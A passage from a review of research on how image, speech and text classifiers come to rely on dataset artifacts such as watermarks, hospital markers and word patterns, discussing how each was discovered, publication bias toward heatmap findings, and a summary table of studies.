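Of ten patterns found in MNLI, BERT used nine and RoBERTa, a related language model with more extensive pretraining, used six. Neither used the pairing of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though its odds ratio was 10.01, so a strong link in the data did not prove that a classifier relied on it. On two collections of film reviews, the system tested 13 word patterns linked to praise or criticism and found that BERT depended on none of them. Such words express the opinion the classifier is supposed to recognise,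 and its answers barely changed when a rewrite dropped the word but kept the opinion.

This approach can find only patterns that can be written as a short program, which excludes many patterns of style and topic. The rewrites can also change more than one thing. When several patterns occur together, the system removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each. Of 100 accepted rewrites checked, 94 kept the correct label. A version for photographs would need programs that detect features such as borders or printed text, and a way to propose them.

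### What prompted each discovery

Researchers started with heatmaps when they had a trained network and a large collection of pictures but did not suspect a particular artifact. DeGrave and colleagues had a second dataset, so they first noticed a problem when performance fell. Müller and Debus knew how watermarked speech enters training data, which gave them a specific feature to test. Heatmaps are most useful when the artifact is visible and a person can recognise it.

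These cases cannot show which approach works best, because researchers rarely publish a search that found nothing. Suppose 200 teams examined heatmaps and 10 found an artifact, while 20 teams tested their classifiers on new data and 8 found one. The literature would contain more discoveries from heatmaps, even though heatmaps had a success rate of 5% and testing on new data had one of 40%. Several of the best-known heatmap cases also come from LRP's developers, who had good reason to present its successes. Unusually, Ravuru and Srivastava report how many of their candidates failed the test, and Anders and colleagues describe an artifact that their method missed.

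The table lists the main cases. "First sign" means what led the researchers to the artifact or to the classifier's fault.

| Study | Artifact | Model | First sign | Intervention and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anders and colleagues | Watermarks, borders and repeated objects in ImageNet | VGG-16 | Clustered heatmaps | Jigsaw pattern added to all pictures: accuracy collapsed, but about 50% after treatment |
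| Bykov and colleagues | Chinese characters in ImageNet | 20 networks | Earlier finding about cartons | Characters added: up to 285 of 1,000 outputs sensitive |
| Kang and colleagues | Watermarks and other context in ImageNet | Three vision transformers | Deleting single tokens | The deletions themselves; no count of watermarks |
| DeGrave and colleagues | Side markers and shoulder position in X-rays | DenseNet-121 | Failed test on other hospitals' data | Markers swapped: log odds up 13.85 in a negative X-ray |
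| Müller and Debus | Inaudible watermark in synthetic speech | Three detector designs and a commercial detector | Comparison of training sets | Watermark added to real speech: 58% false alarms, against 0.3% |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | Word patterns in sentence pairs | BERT and RoBERTa | Search of the training text | Patterns edited out: 9 and 6 of 10 confirmed |
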